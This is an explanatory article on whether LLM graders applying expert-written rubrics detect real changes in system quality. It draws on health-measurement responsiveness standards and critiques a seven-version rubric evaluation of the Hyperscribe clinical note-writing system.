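# Do LLM graders with expert-written rubrics detect real changes in system quality?

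## What does it mean for a grader to be sensitive to a change in quality?

An LLM grader is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that scores the output of another AI system. Many papers call it an "LLM judge". Developers use one when a task has no answer key. For example, a program that drafts medical notes can describe a visit correctly or incorrectly in hundreds of ways, so a clinician has to read each note to judge it, and the developers want new notes judged every time they alter a prompt or switch to a newer model. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) treat expert human graders as the gold standard but describe their work as expensive and slow. They found that an LLM grader sometimes matched or beat non-expert people at less than a thousandth of the cost.

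The expert then writes a rubric instead of reading outputs. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good output, usually with weights. The grader applies it to every output, and the team averages the scores. A version is one configuration of the system's model, prompts and code, and the team ships a new version if its average score is higher than the old one's. This assumes that scores rise and fall with quality. A grader can pass the usual checks and still violate that assumption.

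### From criteria to a score

Rubrics come from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how rubrics are used with language models, sorts them by how finely they divide the assessment. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a mark for each dimension of quality, and an atomic rubric gives a series of yes-or-no verdicts.

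The arithmetic is simple. In the scheme that Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, applied to a clinical note-writing system called Hyperscribe, an expert gives each criterion *i* a positive weight *w*ᵢ, and the grader gives it a satisfaction value *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1. The score is the weighted share satisfied:

score = 100 × (Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ) / (Σ *w*ᵢ)

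Suppose a physician writes three criteria for a note about a patient with a cough. The note should record the new antibiotic and its dose (weight 5), say how long the symptoms have lasted (weight 3), and avoid repeating information already in the chart (weight 2). The grader gives the note 1, 0.5 and 1 on these criteria, so the note earns 5 + 1.5 + 2 = 8.5 points out of 10, or 85%.

If the next version of the system states the duration properly, the score rises to 100%. But the score stays at 85% if the next version instead stops inventing allergies and no criterion mentions them, even though the note is much safer. Once a note has reached 100%, its score can't reflect any further improvement.

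HealthBench, a well-known benchmark that Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. According to Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *HealthBench-Psych*, the grader model takes one criterion at a time and answers yes or no. Dev and colleagues found that, across four expert-graded benchmarks, putting the whole rubric into a single prompt brought scores closer to the experts' than splitting it up did. But they tested accuracy on single outputs, so their result doesn't show which method responds better to a change between versions.

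HealthBench criteria can also carry negative points, with values ranging from −10 to +10. The score is the sum of points for all criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points only. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, work through a case in which a haemophilia patient keeps bleeding after treatment and has falling blood pressure. Immediately telling the user to call for help earns 10 points, failing to do so loses 10, mentioning fluid resuscitation earns 7, and giving a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8. Of these, the assistant under test mentioned only fluids, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −12%.

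Ravichandran and colleagues raise any response's negative score to zero, so that −12% would become zero. Flathers and colleagues apply this clipping only to the average over all conversations, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the official protocol the same way. Suppose an older version had also omitted the fluids and scored −40%. If every response is clipped, both versions score zero and the improvement disappears. Clipping the average can also hide changes in a weak system. On the 119 hardest mental-health conversations, Flathers and colleagues report a score of 0.000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.000. That model could have improved a little or become much worse without changing its score.

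### Four properties that are easy to confuse

A grader's sensitivity to change is how reliably its scores move when a system's quality really changes from one version to the next. This differs from repeatability, agreement with experts, and discrimination. A grader is repeatable if it gives the same output the same score when it runs again. It agrees with experts if its score for a single output is close to the one an expert would give. It discriminates if it can give different scores to outputs of different quality.

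A grader can have the first two properties without the last. In this invented example, an expert and a grader each score four cases under an old and a new version of a system, and the grader gives the same scores on every rerun.

| Case | Expert, old version | Grader, old version | Expert, new version | Grader, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
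| C | 80 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 100 | 90 |

Across the eight outputs, the grader's scores correlate with the expert's at 0.97. But the expert saw every case improve by 10 points between versions, while the grader's average did not change. Nearly all of the agreement comes from both scoring the hard case A lower than the easy case D, a difference unrelated to the change in version.

Something like this happens with real graders. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a grader's scores with reference labels on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because differences between prompts accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the grader's scores. Using the grader to pick the best of the four answers would have achieved 21% of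 the gain from perfect picking.

Agreement figures also depend on whose judgment is used as the standard. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one grader's scores for 1,600 summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Chance inflates agreement too. If a grader and a physician each pass 90% of outputs at random, they will agree 82% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 graders, found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement by 33 to 41 percentage points for every grader. It also found that highly repeatable graders often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position, so they were consistently wrong.

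*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between steadiness and sensitivity most directly. The researchers edited scientific claims in two ways. Some edits altered only the wording or the order of clauses. Others changed whether the claim went beyond its evidence, for example by deleting a hedge or widening the population, and human annotators confirmed the direction of each change. When seven graders were compared at the same high level of steadiness, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. The researchers also prove that neither rate limits the other, so a steady grader can still miss real changes. The edits were very small and tested only one kind of fault. A new version of a product usually changes more than a phrase, so 31.9% is a poor estimate of how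 often a grader would detect a whole upgrade.

A grader that is poor at discrimination, meaning it often fails to separate the two outputs in a pair, may also still detect a difference between two versions, because a version comparison averages over many cases. For example, if a new version is better on each of 1,000 cases and the grader performs about as Landesberg's did, it will score roughly two thirds of the pairs as equal and order the rest correctly about 68% of the time. About 226 cases will then favour the new version and 109 the old one, which is far from the even split expected by chance. This works only if the errors are haphazard. If the rubric has no criterion for what improved, adding cases doesn't help, because the same omission affects every case.

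### What health researchers call responsiveness

Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago with questionnaires. A clinical trial that asks patients about pain or breathlessness needs a questionnaire whose score changes when the patient's condition does, a property called responsiveness. COSMIN, a project that sets standards for such instruments, polled a panel of 43 specialists, who defined responsiveness as the ability to "detect change over time in the construct to be measured" (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010, *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies*). Responsiveness concerns the validity of a change score rather than the validity of a single score, which is the ordinary sense of the term.

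Researchers once disputed whether sensitivity to change needs separate testing. In 1987 the epidemiologist Gordon Guyatt and colleagues described an imaginary questionnaire that gave four patients scores of 5, 9, 13 and 17 and repeated those scores on every later occasion after treatment, although an exercise test showed that all four had improved greatly. Lindeboom, Sprangers and Zwinderman (2005), in *Responsiveness*, reprinted the example and argued that such a case is highly unlikely. They shortened three real questionnaires item by item and found that internal consistency (how closely a form's items vary together) and measured response to change fell together, with correlations of 0.90 to 1.00.

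In *Internal consistency reliability is a poor predictor of responsiveness*, Puhan, Bryant, Guyatt and colleagues (2005) replied that cutting items from a form reduces both internal consistency and responsiveness, so a correlation found that way proves little. Across 79 complete scales and 516 patients, they found a correlation of 0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. Their test is more relevant to choosing a grader, because that choice is also between whole instruments. Whether a form addressed the patient's particular disease or health in general did predict responsiveness. This suggests, though only by analogy, that a rubric written for a single case would respond better to changes in quality than a generic one.

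The COSMIN panel also rejected large or statistically significant score changes as evidence that an instrument is responsive, because the size of the change depends on the treatment as well as the instrument. AI teams routinely rely on this kind of evidence. Angst (2011), in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*, objected that when two instruments follow the same patients through the same treatment, any difference in the change they show must come from the instruments. That is true, but it does not establish which instrument is right. The COSMIN researchers replied with a hypothetical treatment that is expected to have a moderate effect, and three instruments that show a large, a moderate and a small effect. The moderate result is the most credible, and the instrument with the large result may be recording change in patients who did not change.

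A rising score is not by itself evidence that a grader detects improvement, so the evidence has to come from outside the scores. Under the current standard in *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024), an instrument counts as responsive if at least 75% of results match hypotheses that the researchers fixed beforehand, or if it separates changed from unchanged patients well enough on a statistical index. For an LLM grader, the equivalent of such a hypothesis would be a prediction such as "experts prefer version 4 on most cases, so its mean score should be at least five points higher".

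Health researchers also have a rule of thumb for when too many people score at the top of a scale. *Patient-reported outcome measures for hip preservation surgery*, a review, gives the usual threshold: a ceiling effect is significant if more than 15% of people have the highest possible score. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)* explains that researchers can't tell those top scorers apart or measure change in them. Some questionnaires exceed the threshold, and *Translation, Cultural Adaptation, and Psychometric Properties of the Danish Version* found 22.8% of respondents at the maximum on one scale of a Danish form for patients taking anti-clotting drugs. Rubric scores also have a maximum, 100%, and a team can quickly count its perfect outputs. The 15% threshold is a convention, and a team expecting a small gain might want a stricter one.

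### Two errors, and four things that move a score

A team can miss a real change in quality or report one that did not happen. Missing an improvement wastes good work. Missing a deterioration is worse, because the damaged version goes out to users with a reassuring score. A false report of improvement leads the team to continue with an approach that isn't working. The two errors need separate estimates because a simple average of the two success rates would give the same mark to graders that fail in opposite ways. A grader that gives everything the same score never raises a false alarm but misses every change. A grader that reacts to every edit catches every change but raises a false alarm whenever an edit leaves quality the same.

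Even without noise, an average score can falsely suggest that a system's quality has changed. The team wants to measure the system, but the score also depends on the cases, the rubric and the grader. Changing the cases can make a model look far worse. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.627 on the full set of mental-health conversations that Flathers and colleagues assembled, but 0.408 on the hard ones. Changing the grader also shifts scores. Flathers and colleagues had three models grade the same stored answers from 20 systems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores averaged 0.109 higher than GPT-4.1's. That gap is larger than the one between the first and fourteenth systems in their ranking.

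COSMIN's guideline treats a questionnaire with a new response scale or scoring rule as a different instrument, whose properties need fresh evidence. The same caution applies when a team rewrites its rubric in the same week it changes its model. If the team has kept the old model's outputs, it can rescore them under the new rubric and compare them with the new model's scores. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the model or the rubric changed the score.

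### Tau, tie rate and paired AUROC

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of items, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total. Four outputs make six pairs, so two rankings that disagree about one pair have a tau of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings −1. The three graders in the mental-health study had taus of 0.926 to 0.947 with one another, which for 20 systems means that they disagreed about roughly five to seven pairs out of 190. They did so while differing in generosity, because tau depends on order alone. (Variants of tau adjust for ties.)

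The tie rate is the share of compared pairs in which the grader gives both outputs the same score. Some ties are correct, since two outputs can be equally good. Landesberg's reference labels tied on 16.1% of pairs, but the grader used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100 and tied on 66.5%. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports tie rates of about 24% to 45% for graders comparing search results, with more ties when the results were closer in quality.

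Paired AUROC combines ordering and ties in one number. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines ordinary AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with half credit for ties. The paired form compares only matched outputs, such as two answers to the same case, where one is known to be better. If the better output scores higher in 30 of 100 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 60, the paired AUROC is (30 + 60/2)/100 = 0.60. Excluding the ties would inflate the result to 0.75.

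A grader can get a value of 0.5, which is chance level, either by guessing or by tying on everything. The tie rate distinguishes these two problems, which need different remedies. Landesberg had the same model compare two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone. On 7,000 pairs, the tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and agreement with ties counted as half rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Much of the information needed to tell the answers apart had been available to the model but was lost in the coarse scores.

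## What happened when one deployed system was graded across seven versions?

Hyperscribe listens to a medical appointment and turns the conversation into entries in the patient's electronic chart. Its maker, Canvas Medical, also makes the electronic health record in which it runs. In April 2026 a team led by the company's staff published two papers on an experiment in which an LLM grader scored seven versions of Hyperscribe against clinicians' rubrics. One paper presents the rubric method and concludes that it detected meaningful differences between versions. The other, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), also reports what clinicians wrote about Hyperscribe while using it with real patients. The comments are hard to reconcile with the scores, because users complained much less after the team changed prompts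 and data formats, but changes of the same kind had left the median score unchanged.

Hyperscribe processes the audio of an appointment in short segments. It transcribes the speech, labels the speakers, picks out things to record, such as a new medication, and fills in the details. It then turns each item into a "command", a structured chart entry such as a prescription or a diagnosis. Every case in the experiment began with a finished transcript, so the experiment tested only the steps after transcription.

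### How the team built the rubrics

The benchmark has 823 cases. The team took 736 of them from real appointments with 168 patients and generated the other 87 with o3, an OpenAI model. Each case has a transcript, the patient's history and usually the note as it stood at that moment. The median transcript has 419 words, about three minutes of speech. Each real patient appears in more than four cases on average, so the benchmark provides less independent evidence than 823 unrelated cases would.

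To write a rubric, a clinician read the transcript and the history, then compared three to five notes that different versions of Hyperscribe had produced for that case. The clinician marked the best note and the worst note and wrote weighted criteria for what Hyperscribe should have produced, typically about five. The LLM grader then scored both notes three times. The team accepted the rubric only if

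lowest score of the best note > highest score of the worst note

Suppose the best note scores 90%, 90% and 80% over three runs, and the worst scores 70%, 75% and 70%. The rubric passes, because the best note's lowest score (80%) is higher than the worst note's highest (75%). If the worst note had reached 80% on any run, the rubric would have failed.

Twenty clinicians wrote 5,797 rubrics in this way, and 3,060 passed (the paper gives 3,108 elsewhere). The team used two per case, each from a different clinician, for a total of 1,646. It also had o3 write one rubric per case, without the best-and-worst test, to see whether a model's rubrics would rank notes the same way as the clinicians' rubrics.

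The clinicians worked 919 hours over five months. Shah and colleagues calculate that each rubric that passed took 17.7 minutes, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. Dividing the hours by only the 1,646 rubrics the team used gives about 33 minutes and $56 per rubric. The o3 rubrics cost roughly two cents each.

For every version, the team generated ten notes per case, five with OpenAI's models and five with Anthropic's. The seven versions produced about 57,000 notes, which cost about $15,000 to generate and $10,000 to grade. The method is attractive because testing another version costs about $3,600 and needs no clinician. At $100 an hour, the clinicians' time would have cost more than three times as much as all the computing.

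### Four flat versions, then a jump

A quarter of a version's scores lie below the first quartile in this table, and a quarter lie above the third.

| Version | Main change | Median | First quartile | Third quartile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control baseline | None (reference point) | 84.0% | 54.2% | 90.0% | 33.1 |
| 2. Next branch | Prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% | 90.0% | 33.9 |
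| 3. JSON schema | Format of the structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% | 89.9% | 33.8 |
| 4. Hierarchical detection | Looks for items section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% | 89.0% | 30.9 |
| 5. Model updates | Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% | 100.0% | 27.9 |
| 6. Model switching | Smaller models for simpler steps | 94.8% | 81.0% | 100.0% | 28.3 |
| 7. Prompt minimization | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 28.8 |

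Over the first four versions, the median score fell by 0.7 points. After the team adopted newer models, the median rose by 11.4 points and the first quartile by 22.5. Shah and colleagues infer that better models improved quality more than changes to prompts or data formats did.

The last two versions were meant to save money. Sending simpler steps to smaller models cut costs by an estimated 20% to 30%, and the shorter prompts used 4% to 6% fewer tokens than the baseline's. The team reports no measurable loss of quality from the smaller models, based on medians of 94.8% and 94.7%. However, similar medians can't show that two versions are equal unless the grader could have detected a difference.

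The table may also combine scores from rubrics written by clinicians and rubrics written by o3. Shah and colleagues write that they used 2,469 rubrics in the experiments, the sum of the clinicians' 1,646 and o3's 823, and that they scored each note against every rubric for its case. If the table includes all of them, a third of the scores are based on rubrics o3 wrote.

The medians don't show that some scores were very poor. After the model update, three quarters of the scores were at or above 81%, yet the standard deviation was still about 28 points, only three points lower than before. A spread that wide requires a minority of scores far below the rest, such as nearly a tenth at zero or a quarter at around 30%. Failed runs can't account for this, because the system eventually produced a note in 99.6% of attempts. The low scores could come from bad notes or from rubrics with odd criteria,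 and finding out would require reading the notes. For a medical product, these low scores may matter more than the rise in the median.

### Did the method detect real changes?

The team kept the cases, the rubrics and the grader the same throughout, so the jump at version 5 must come from the notes themselves. This shows that the grader can tell at least some notes apart. It doesn't show whether a clinician would also see an 11-point improvement, or a larger or smaller one, or whether the first four versions really were equally good.

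The rubric paper's main evidence that its rubrics distinguish better notes from worse ones is that the best note outscored the worst by a median of 82.9 points. Much of that gap comes from the procedure. The clinician chose the two notes before writing the criteria, knowing that the rubric had to separate them, and the team discarded every rubric that didn't. If two notes differ only in whether they mention a knee brace, they will score 100 points apart on a rubric whose only criterion is the knee brace. One of the clinicians said that scoring some cases felt like finding "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scheme.

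The acceptance rule is also easier to pass than it looks. It requires only a gap above zero, and the grader gives almost the same score on every run, so a rubric of criteria unrelated to quality would pass about half the time if ties were rare. Clinicians wrote seven rubrics per case on average, so they could presumably try again after a failure. The 53% pass rate doesn't show that their criteria were better than arbitrary ones, though they surely were.

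The 82.9-point gap between two notes on the same conversation also looks strange, because it is seven times the difference in the table between the medians before and after the model update. Some of this is expected, since the clinicians were comparing extremes, which always differ more than typical cases do. Even so, the comparison suggests that the gap reflects how the clinicians wrote the rubrics more than how finely the rubrics measure quality. A better test would apply each rubric to pairs of notes that the clinician who wrote it had never seen, and ask other clinicians which note they preferred.

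The rubric paper also reports that scores hardly changed when the grader ran again, with a median range of 0.00 points. This shows only that the scores are repeatable, and the acceptance rule makes this figure look better too, because a rubric with erratic scores is more likely to fail the rule.

Shah and colleagues report that clinicians favoured notes from Anthropic's models, giving figures of 72.1% "selected as best" for Anthropic and 56.8% for OpenAI. These figures come from the clinicians' own choices of best and worst notes, made before they wrote the rubric criteria, so they don't show whether the rubrics detect differences between models.

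The percentages are puzzling. The paper also gives "net preference" rates of +44.2 for Anthropic and +13.6 for OpenAI, which match the share of notes marked best minus the share marked worst, counting only notes that a clinician marked one or the other. Each review produced one best note and one worst note, so the best share across all sources must be 50%. Both vendors can be above 50% only if a third source did badly or the team calculated the figures differently. The third source could plausibly be Google's models, since Canvas Medical's *The Age Old Battle of Healthcare*, the post that announced Hyperscribe, lists Google's tools alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The clinicians' preference for Anthropic could still help check the rubrics. The team has five notes from each vendor for every case and version, and if the rubrics capture what the clinicians liked, Anthropic's notes should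 score higher.

The most serious omission is that no clinicians did a blind comparison of notes from versions 1 and 4, or from versions 4 and 5, to judge which were better. They might have found version 4 clearly better than version 1, or version 5's notes more complete than version 4's but no more useful. Without such a comparison, the study lacks the outside evidence needed to claim that the grader detects real changes in quality.

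Blinded reading is feasible for AI scribes. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes* describes a study that Ashok Reddy and colleagues published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five standardised primary care cases and obtained notes from 11 AI scribes and 18 people. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing where each came from. The study compared AI scribes with people, but the same design would work for comparing versions of one product. Because it started from audio, the study also tested speech recognition, which the Hyperscribe benchmark leaves out.

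### What users reported

Clinicians using Hyperscribe could type comments during or after an appointment. Shah and colleagues analysed 107 comments written from September to December 2025. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, and positive remarks rose from 14.3% to 45.0%.

The largest group, 42 comments, concerned commands that Hyperscribe failed to produce properly. Many of these were about the assessment and plan, the part of a note that gives the clinician's reasoning and what should happen next. One clinician liked the rest of a note but complained that its plan was a single sentence. Another 22 comments dealt with the recording controls, and 18 with notes that were too wordy or too compressed. Eight described words attributed to the wrong person, as when the system recorded a father's psychiatric history as the patient's own. The remaining group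 was 26 comments of praise. (Some comments fall into more than one group.)

The team credits its own repairs for the improvement. To stop the misattributions, it rewrote a prompt to distinguish between patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech-to-text provider with better speaker recognition. To fix the short plans, it changed how the system detects items to record, reorganised the data format and let users add their own instructions. Shah and colleagues report that complaints about short plans almost disappeared after a release in November 2025.

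These repairs closely resemble the changes in versions 2 to 4, which affected prompts, data formats and the detection of items. None of those versions had a median above the baseline. The paper does not match releases to versions, so the resemblance may be imperfect. But if the team is right about why complaints fell, its rubrics showed little sign of an improvement that users noticed within weeks.

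The mismatch matters in practice because Canvas Medical uses the scores to decide what to release. According to its *How We Govern Clinical AI* (2026), the company tests every candidate version on the full benchmark and ships no change without quantitative evidence. For versions 2 to 4, that evidence was a median slightly below the baseline, so a rule requiring a higher median would have blocked all three. Requiring only a steady median would let them through, but it would also let through any harmful change that the rubrics fail to detect.

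### Why complaints might fall while the median stays flat

The comments may be misleading, and the sample is small. The monthly percentages are consistent with as few as 14 comments in September, 11 of them reporting errors, and 20 in December, 6 of them reporting errors. Even with those counts, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 75 times, if the comments were independent of one another.

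The source of the comments is a bigger problem than their number. They came from early-adopter practices, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that enthusiastic users may be overrepresented. One annoyed clinician can also send several comments. The figures are shares of comments, not rates of error per appointment, so the error share can fall because satisfied users write more often or because frustrated ones give up. The team replies that comments kept arriving and that users had moved on to requesting new features, which suggests that they were still engaged. This is reasonable evidence against a mass departure, but it doesn't show that the same people commented in both September and December.

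Users also learn how Hyperscribe works. In seven of the recorded investigations, the team responded by explaining this to the customer. A clinician who learns that a field needs a manual trigger will stop reporting it as a fault, even though the notes are no better.

A comparison group would resolve much of this uncertainty. Abridge, which also makes AI scribes, says it introduces model updates in stages to randomised groups of clinicians. If Canvas Medical had done the same, it could have compared comments from users with and without an update in the same month. It would still depend on users choosing to comment, but changes in their mood or experience would affect both groups.

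If users did get better notes, the benchmark could not have measured all of the improvement. Each case starts from a fixed transcript, so a better speech-to-text provider can't change its score. A new pause button can't either, and Shah and colleagues say that rubric-based evaluation could not detect the interface problems. Three of the six engineering improvements in their summary of the comments concerned the recording controls. Still, misattribution and controls account for only 30 of the 90 complaints when counted by group. The other 60 were about what the notes contained, which the rubrics are supposed to measure.

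Using the median may explain some of the rest. People write in about bad notes, so their comments depend heavily on the worst outputs, which the median doesn't measure. Version 4's first quartile was 58.5%, compared with 50.0% for version 3 and 54.2% for the baseline. Version 4's main change was to search complex appointments section by section, while simple ones still went through a single model call. An improvement confined to complex cases could easily raise the first quartile without moving the median. But the evidence for this is thin. The gain over the baseline is only 4.3 points, the table has no confidence intervals, and a rubric with about five criteria produces scores in large steps, so a quartile can jump when few notes have changed. Versions 2 and 3 had lower first quartiles than the baseline, so there is no sign there that their changes helped poor notes.

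The team may also have given too much credit to its prompt and format changes. Its pipeline runs on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, so users may have received a better model in the same months as better prompts. In that case the comments and the scores would agree, since both would show a large gain from new models and little from anything else. This is the simplest way to reconcile them, and it would be easy to check against the company's release dates.

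The explanation most damaging to the method is that the rubrics lacked criteria for what improved. A survey of the clinicians gives some reason to suspect this. They repeatedly named treatment plans as hard to turn into criteria, and one said that rubrics tended to be generic, mostly in cases involving plans. Short plans were also one of the two main concerns in the largest group of user complaints. The clinicians also had trouble writing criteria for speaker attribution, another problem that users reported and the team fixed. So the rubrics may have been weakest in two of the areas where Hyperscribe changed most.

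Some users wanted fuller notes and others wanted shorter ones, so the team let each practice specify its own style. A rubric written by a clinician elsewhere also can't show that users now get the level of detail they asked for, and it may even penalise notes for having it.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the published figures can't separate them. A good start would be to have clinicians compare notes from versions 1 and 4 on 200 cases, without knowing which version wrote which note. If they showed no preference, that would support the flat median and cast doubt on the team's account of its repairs. If they clearly preferred version 4, the rubrics or the median would be at fault. Another 200 cases could be used to compare versions 4 and 5 in the same way. At 18 minutes a case, the median time clinicians reported for their rubric work, both comparisons would take 120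 hours, about an eighth of the time spent on the rubrics. The actual time should be shorter, because the clinicians wouldn't have to write rubrics.

It would be better if researchers with no stake in Hyperscribe generated fresh notes and had clinicians compare them. Canvas Medical funded the research, and its employees and contractors designed the study, ran it and drafted the papers. The other five authors helped to evaluate the rubrics. The people who chose what to measure and report therefore had an interest in the product, though that doesn't make the scores wrong. Outsiders could run the new comparison because the company has published Hyperscribe's source code, and the team is sharing the de-identified cases and rubrics through PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data.

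## Did the rubrics get better, or did the outputs become harder to tell apart?

If a language model could write rubrics as well as clinicians do, the Hyperscribe method would no longer need its most expensive step. Shah and colleagues conclude that o3's rubrics matched or beat the clinicians' on one measure in the later versions, partly because o3's rubrics improved. But the rubrics can't have improved, because o3 wrote each one only once and only the notes changed between versions.

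The team used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rubrics agreed. For each case, it ranked a version's ten notes by score under each clinician's rubric and under o3's, calculated tau between the rankings, and then took the median over all cases. No clinician ranked the ten notes directly, so "clinician-clinician" tau compares two clinicians' rubrics, both applied by the same LLM grader.

| Version | Clinician-o3 tau | Clinician-clinician tau | Difference |
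|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control baseline | 0.39 | 0.55 | −0.16 |
| 2. Next branch | 0.36 | 0.51 | −0.15 |
| 3. JSON schema | 0.44 | 0.57 | −0.13 |
| 4. Hierarchical detection | 0.34 | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| 5. Model updates | 0.45 | 0.38 | +0.07 |
| 6. Model switching | 0.46 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| 7. Prompt minimization | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Between the first four versions and the last three, the average clinician-clinician tau fell by about 0.12 and the average clinician-o3 tau rose by 0.06. So about two thirds of the narrowing of the gap between them comes from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other.

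Shah and colleagues give two causes, ceiling compression (the bunching of scores near the maximum as a system improves) and "LLM rubric improvement". They argue that compression should have lowered both columns, but clinician-o3 tau didn't fall, so they infer that the second cause also contributed.

### How better notes can lower agreement

The first half of this explanation is sound. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, define a rater's reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated:

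reliability = (variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

This is also the correlation to expect between two such raters. Suppose each rater makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the true quality of the notes has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 400/(400 + 25), or 0.94. For normally distributed scores, the expected tau is (2/π) × arcsin(correlation), or 0.78.

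| Spread of true quality (standard deviation) | Correlation between raters | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 10 points | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The raters are equally accurate in the top and bottom rows, but their errors matter more when the notes are closer in quality.

Grant reviewers' scores also become less reliable when the proposals are limited to the better-rated ones. Erosheva and her co-authors analysed scores for 2,076 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health and found that a single reviewer's reliability was 0.34 over the full range. The estimate was exactly zero when they included only the top-rated proposals and these made up less than 69% of the total. An earlier study of 25 funded proposals also found no agreement between reviewers, which others cited as evidence that peer review is arbitrary.

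The drop to zero is probably exaggerated, because the researchers selected the best proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. A proposal with one poor score needs a good score from someone else to be selected, so the selection itself creates disagreement. Tamblyn, Girard and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, studied a Canadian competition in which new reviewers scored the 1,096 applications that advanced from a first round of 3,156. Reliability fell from 0.54 in the first round to 0.25 in the second. But the second-round reviewers judged research plans instead of applicants' records, so the narrower range of applications may not explain all of the fall.

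The compression that Shah and colleagues report could explain the whole decline in clinician-clinician tau. In the simple model above, tau falls from 0.53 to 0.41 if the true spread among a case's ten notes shrinks by about a quarter. They report that "separation margins" shrank from 17–24 points to 8–9. They don't define these margins, but if the margins track the spread within a case, the drop is more than large enough. The standard deviation of all scores fell by only about 14%, but it includes differences between cases, which don't affect how notes rank within a case.

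### The o3 rubrics stayed the same

In their companion paper, Shah and colleagues list the 823 o3 rubrics as a one-time cost of about $14, so the same set served all seven versions. o3 wrote them from the transcript, the patient's history and the existing chart note, without seeing the notes under test, so the later versions could not have influenced them.

Shah and colleagues correctly attribute the fall in clinician-clinician tau to the notes becoming harder to rank, not to the clinicians becoming less consistent. The same reasoning applies to o3, because its rubrics were also fixed.

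More charitably, o3's unchanged rubrics may have worked better on newer notes. But that would be because these criteria happened to fit these notes, which gives no reason to expect the next rubric o3 writes to be any better.

The argument that compression should have lowered both columns also assumes that every rubric measures the same quality with its own random error, as in the worked example. Real rubrics contain different criteria, so better notes can move the two taus in opposite directions.

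In an invented case, each rubric has two equally weighted criteria. Clinician A's criteria are the dose of a drug and the duration of symptoms, Clinician B's are the dose and a follow-up date, and o3's are the duration and the follow-up date. Five of the old version's ten notes omit the dose. Of those five, one also omits the duration and another omits the follow-up date. The new version always gives the dose, but one note still omits the duration and another omits the follow-up date.

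The table uses tau-b, a common variant that adjusts for ties. It equals (*C* − *D*)/√(*P*₁*P*₂), where *C* is the number of pairs that the two rubrics rank in the same order, *D* is the number they rank in opposite orders, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the numbers of pairs that are not tied under the first and second rubrics.

| Rubrics compared | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician A and clinician B | 24/29 = 0.83 | −1/9 = −0.11 |
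| o3 and either clinician | 13/√(29 × 16) = 0.60 | 8/√(9 × 16) = 0.67 |

Both clinicians' rubrics penalise the missing dose, but o3's does not. Once the new version fixes that fault, the clinicians' rubrics no longer penalise any of the same faults, while o3's still penalises one fault in common with each of them. Tau between the two clinicians' rubrics falls sharply and tau between the clinicians' rubrics and o3's rises slightly, even though no rubric has changed.

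The example is extreme, and Hyperscribe's criteria may not overlap in this way. But it shows that ceiling compression alone could produce the pattern.

### Other possible causes

Ties are another possible explanation. In each of the last three versions, at least a quarter of scores were 100%, so ties at that score must have been common. o3's rubrics may have produced fewer ties because they always had four to six criteria, whereas a clinician's could have just one. Regrading the same note also changed its score by a median of 0.75 points under o3's rubrics and 0.00 under the clinicians', which may mean that the grader gave more partial marks on o3's criteria.

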